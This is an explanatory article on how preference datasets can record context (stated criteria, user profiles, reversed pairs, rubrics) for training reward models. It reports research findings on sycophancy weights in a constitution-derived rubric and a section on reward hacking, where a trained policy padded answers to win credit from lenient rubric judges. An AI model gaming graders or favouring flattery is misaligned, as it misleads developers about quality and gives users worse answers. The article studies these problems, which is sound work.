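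In another of their tests, the fine-tuned model predicted real votes from Chatbot Arena correctly 77.2% of the time without added context. When GPT-4 guessed a likely criterion from the prompt and the two answers, accuracy rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the voter had chosen, its criterion raised accuracy to 90.9%. That criterion partly reveals the vote, so developers couldn't expect the same gain on new requests. Still, the small gain when GPT-4 hadn't seen the vote suggests that a language model often can't reconstruct what the voter had in mind. Annotators who write down their assumptions would supply that information directly, and developers could use their notes to train a separate model to infer context.

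### Six ways to record context

The most direct design is to have annotators judge the same answers under several prompts. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a synthetic version of this. ChatGPT answered 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four fields: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. For each field, the answer written for that field was labelled better than the others. Someone who asks for "the top valuable movies" at a film seminar may want an analysis of the acting, while someone who asks at a business event may want commercial value. The researchers used ChatGPT because collecting customized preferences from people would have been far more expensive. Nobody compared the answers, so the labels are right only if each practitioner's answer suits the field.

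Writing a short reason for each choice, as HelpSteer3's annotators did, takes less work because the annotator has already read both answers. A reason such as "it was shorter" records what decided the choice but not when a shorter answer is better. To record that, the annotator would also have to write, for example, that the text must fit on a card.

A system prompt can describe the purpose of a whole dataset. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that replaces several separate ones by using a different system prompt for each kind of preference. This is easy to do, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that reward models failed to learn the effect of the context when each system prompt appeared only with its own set of requests during training.

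Separate labels for accuracy, tone and concision let developers combine the same judgments differently for different uses. A rubric lists requirements for a particular prompt and can give each one a weight.

| Design | Main cost | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers under several prompts | One judgment per prompt | A reversal | Why the ranking changed |
| Stated reason or criterion | A sentence per choice | The quality that decided | Where that quality stops mattering |
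| User profile | One description per user | Needs that recur across requests | The purpose of one request |
| System prompt | One text per product or dataset | A standing purpose or audience | Differences between requests |
| Separate labels per attribute | One label per attribute | How the answers differ in each quality | How much each quality counts in a context |
| Rubric | Writing criteria and checking each one | Several requirements and their weights | Requirements nobody thought of |

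These designs work better together. For example, a profile might record that the nurse likes plain language, but the same nurse may want 80 words for a card and 240 for a training course.

### Inferring a profile from a few choices

Developers may be able to infer a user's profile from past choices instead of asking for one. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles of invented users, then label the reversal test set as five of them would. One user valued precise, practical information and disliked filler, while another wanted answers to cover ethical and cultural questions. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a new profile of each user based on between 2 and 32 of their choices on other prompts. The fine-tuned Mistral model used that profile to judge the test pairs. The table shows how often it agreed with the labels.

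| Context | Average of five users | User 3 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 31.3% | 53.0% |
| Profile inferred from 2 labels | 63.7% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Profile inferred from 8 labels | 69.6% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Profile inferred from 32 labels | 76.2% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| True profile | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 labels gave about 85% of the gain from the true profile. The benefit was greatest for users such as User 3, whose preferences conflicted with the model's defaults. For User 5, even the true profile helped only moderately. With two labels, the results depended heavily on which two GPT-4 was given, and the estimated error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.0 point for 32 labels.

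Real users would probably be harder to describe. The researchers discarded four of 20 candidate profiles because GPT-4's choices changed too often when the answers swapped places, then picked five that differed clearly from one another. People are less consistent than these profiles, as the repeated comparisons described earlier showed. The profiles also predict their own labels imperfectly. When GPT-4 Turbo scored answers one at a time using the true profiles, it matched only 73.8% of the labels it had produced.

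### Why adding reversed pairs can backfire

Preference data can show that a ranking depends on context by repeating a pair with a different prompt and the opposite label, but a reward model trained on such pairs may not learn this dependence. Mao and colleagues copied a random half of the pairs in a set of Reddit preferences, swapped the copies' labels, and ended each copied prompt with one of two fixed length requests, such as "Give a response that is as short as possible". Ordinary training with these added pairs gave a less accurate reward model.

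The table breaks down the results by section of RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 84.9% | 31.3% | 42.8% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| With reversed pairs, ordinary training | 80.7% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 36.5% | 46.4% |
| With reversed pairs, prioritized training | 84.3% | 30.9% | 43.2% | 46.7% | 51.6% |

Ordinary training got worse in every section, most of all in reasoning. This is partly because a reward model that ignores the added sentence gives the two responses the same score gap in both copies of a pair. The original and reversed labels then cancel out, so the model learns nothing from the pair about length, accuracy or any other quality.

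Cancellation alone doesn't explain why the model came to favor the originally rejected answers. Mao and colleagues explain that length alone predicts the reversed labels, which makes them easier to learn than the original ones. The model also has to tell which of two fixed sentences ends the prompt, but that is still much easier than judging which Reddit answer people would find more helpful.

Fine-tuning on reversals had the opposite effect for Pitis and colleagues, whose Mistral model became more accurate on RewardBench as well as on the reversals. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

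- **Variety.** Mao and colleagues used two sentences, while the other dataset has a separate pair of criteria for each of more than 10,000 training pairs.
- **Kind of reversal.** The instructions to GPT-4 ruled out superficial criteria such as "level of detail" and direct opposites such as concision and elaboration. They therefore excluded almost exactly the reversal that Mao and colleagues used.
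- **Quality of both answers.** GPT-4 filtered out pairs unless both answers were good. In the reversed Reddit pairs, the new winner had lost the original comparison and may have been worse in every respect except length.
- **Starting point.** The Mistral model was already a trained reward model and already used context fairly well, while Mao and colleagues trained a new one.
- **Ordinary preferences.** About 40% of the Mistral model's training samples came from UltraFeedback, with neutral contexts such as "Overall quality". These could teach it to keep its usual ranking when the context gives no reason to change it.

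Model size is unlikely to be the only explanation, since the same reversals raised the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter Gemma reward model from 76.1% to 96.8% with criteria and from 65.5% to 90.9% with scenarios. But no experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Reversals still seem to matter. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned the Mistral model on 40,000 samples from the Preference Collection, which includes a criterion for every pair but wasn't built around reversals. Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench, where the system prompt determines which answer is better, fell from 67.9% to 64.1%, whereas fine-tuning on reversals had raised it. A training set therefore needs contexts that change the ranking and are varied enough that the model can't rely on a simple rule about length instead.

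### Reward models that read a standard

If the dataset states the standard behind each label, a reward model can take that standard as an input. Developers can then change what the model rewards by changing the stated standard. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write criteria for each prompt before scoring the answers. An answer's final score is a weighted sum of its scores on each criterion. In the paper's example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to favor lists might reward a shallow outline, while criteria such as depth of explanation would favor an essay.

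Gupta and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed list of criteria, some measure of quality is uncorrelated with every weighted combination of them. This means no single list can work for every purpose. But the proof deliberately constructs such a measure, so it doesn't show how often a good list would fail on real requests.

Writing new criteria for each prompt helps only if the criteria are right. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compared principles that language models wrote for themselves with a filtered set containing only principles that had led to the correct verdict. The models' own principles barely improved their judgments. On the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, the filtered principles raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. Filtering requires knowing the correct verdict, so developers can do it with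 training data but not with a new request.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to follow principles that people had written. They collected 200 principles covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Ten language models wrote answers intended to follow each test principle, and the verdicts of four other models determined the correct rankings.

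| Judge | Accuracy on unseen principles |
|---|---|
| RewardAnything, 8B | 81.9% |
| Same design, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, 8B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The principle clearly helped, but this benchmark is a weaker test of context than the preference reversals. Each principle had its own set of answers, and some were probably better by almost any standard, so a reward model that never saw the principle could still do much better than chance.

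On RM-Bench, Yu and colleagues gave the model a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. It scored 84.4% on the hard comparisons, which pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. A Skywork reward model given the same principle scored 52.6%. They found that principles worked best when they stated clear priorities and rules. For example, "Be accurate and concise" doesn't specify which answer should win if one is more accurate and the other is shorter.

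### A rubric built from Claude's constitution

Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect because each criterion has its own score and weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 items. They used 89 items that varied in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three models, from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, each ranked candidate answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a weight to each item so that the weighted sum of the scores reproduced each model's rankings.

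The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. So labels can reward a behavior that the written standard discourages. The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma favored agreement for its own sake, since agreement may have occurred together with a quality the rubric didn't include. But the researchers could see the weight and change it, which they couldn't do in an ordinary reward model.

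In a test of the correction, models rated a text both when the user said they liked it and when the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy made the two ratings more similar, even for a kind of text that wasn't in the training data. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviors could have only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. The labels therefore determined how much a behavior counted, but not whether it counted for or against. The results were similar.

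A sign constraint works for a behavior that is undesirable in every context. It doesn't work for length, because whether a longer answer is better depends on the request, and the weights are the same for every prompt. An item for length would have to include the context in its definition, for example "longer than the request calls for". The rubric already does this for some behaviors. To score sycophancy, the grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. For critical feedback, the rubric has separate items for being too harsh and too soft, and an answer isn't penalized for omitting criticism when none is needed.

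### Invented contexts, cost and privacy

Much of the evidence for recording context comes from contexts that language models wrote. GPT-4 wrote the whole reversal dataset, and Pitis and colleagues checked samples of it themselves. Real requests may have vaguer contexts or several that conflict. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their data is mostly English, covers only single exchanges and may not reflect all users, and call for data collected from people. In the meantime, developers can have people check synthetic data. Two annotators reviewed every ranking in the *RewardAnything* benchmark, which kept only the rankings that both accepted. They agreed 89% of the time. The model's training data, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, received no such check.

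Some designs cost more than others. Judging 1,000 pairs under three prompts takes 3,000 judgments, while a profile takes one description per user. Gaebler and colleagues note that collecting separate human feedback for each attribute is hard to extend to a full specification of an assistant's behavior. Language models can do part of the work, and smaller ones can do it more cheaply. Gupta and colleagues, for example, trained Llama 2 models to imitate GPT-4's criteria and scores. Developers could also collect the more expensive records only for pairs on which annotators strongly disagree.

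A profile may contain sensitive information, such as a user's health or income. Annotators can often leave out the user's identity and record only the fact that affects the ranking. For the appointment card, for example, they need only record "must fit in 100 words", without naming the clinic. But omitting the profile doesn't remove the risk. If 32 choices are enough to infer most of what a profile contributes, someone's choices can reveal much of the same information.

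### Criteria that reward more and more content

Written criteria can also fail when a policy learns to satisfy them without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One language model checked answers against the criteria during training, and three stronger ones checked the results.

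Many of the gains were false when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. In medicine, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. That share stayed between 15% and 21% when the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge. GPT-4o-mini sometimes accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement.

A better judge couldn't correct flaws in the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, three judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

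The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Each rubric was specific to its prompt, but nearly all favored adding content, so together they may have produced something close to a context-free preference for longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. They didn't test whether different weights would have prevented the decline, and they trained only one model per setting.

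*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some rubric criteria at each training step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes faults in the rubric before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise and reweight criteria during training. A rubric for a request that calls for brevity also needs criteria that penalize unnecessary content.

### A complete record of one preference

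The record below combines these designs for the appointment card. It uses invented judgments of the two vaccine accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Explain how vaccines work. |
| Stated context | A nurse will print the text on an appointment card with room for 100 words. |
| Assumed context | The readers are patients without medical training. |
| Answers | A has 240 words, with an example and two caveats. B has 80 words. Both are accurate. |
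| Judgment | All five annotators strongly prefer B. |
| Deciding criterion | The text fits on the card and explains the main idea. |
| Reversal | If a student asks for a full explanation, all five strongly prefer A. |
| Higher priority | Accuracy. If a false statement is added to B, an accurate 80-word account beats it. |
| Irrelevant change | If the nurse mentions believing that Jenner first vaccinated someone in 1789, B still wins. |
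| Not checked | Whether the clinic requires a warning about side effects |

Developers can turn this record into four training comparisons. B beats A under the nurse's request, which contradicts the rule that longer answers are always better. The ranking reverses under the student's request, which rules out a general preference for short answers. B still wins when the remark about Jenner is added, so the model can't just reverse its ranking whenever a prompt contains an extra sentence. The model learns from the comparison with the false statement that fitting on the card isn't enough.

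The assumption about the readers has its own field because the nurse never stated it. If the clinic later explains that the cards are for medical students, developers can find every label that relied on the assumption and ask annotators to judge those pairs again.
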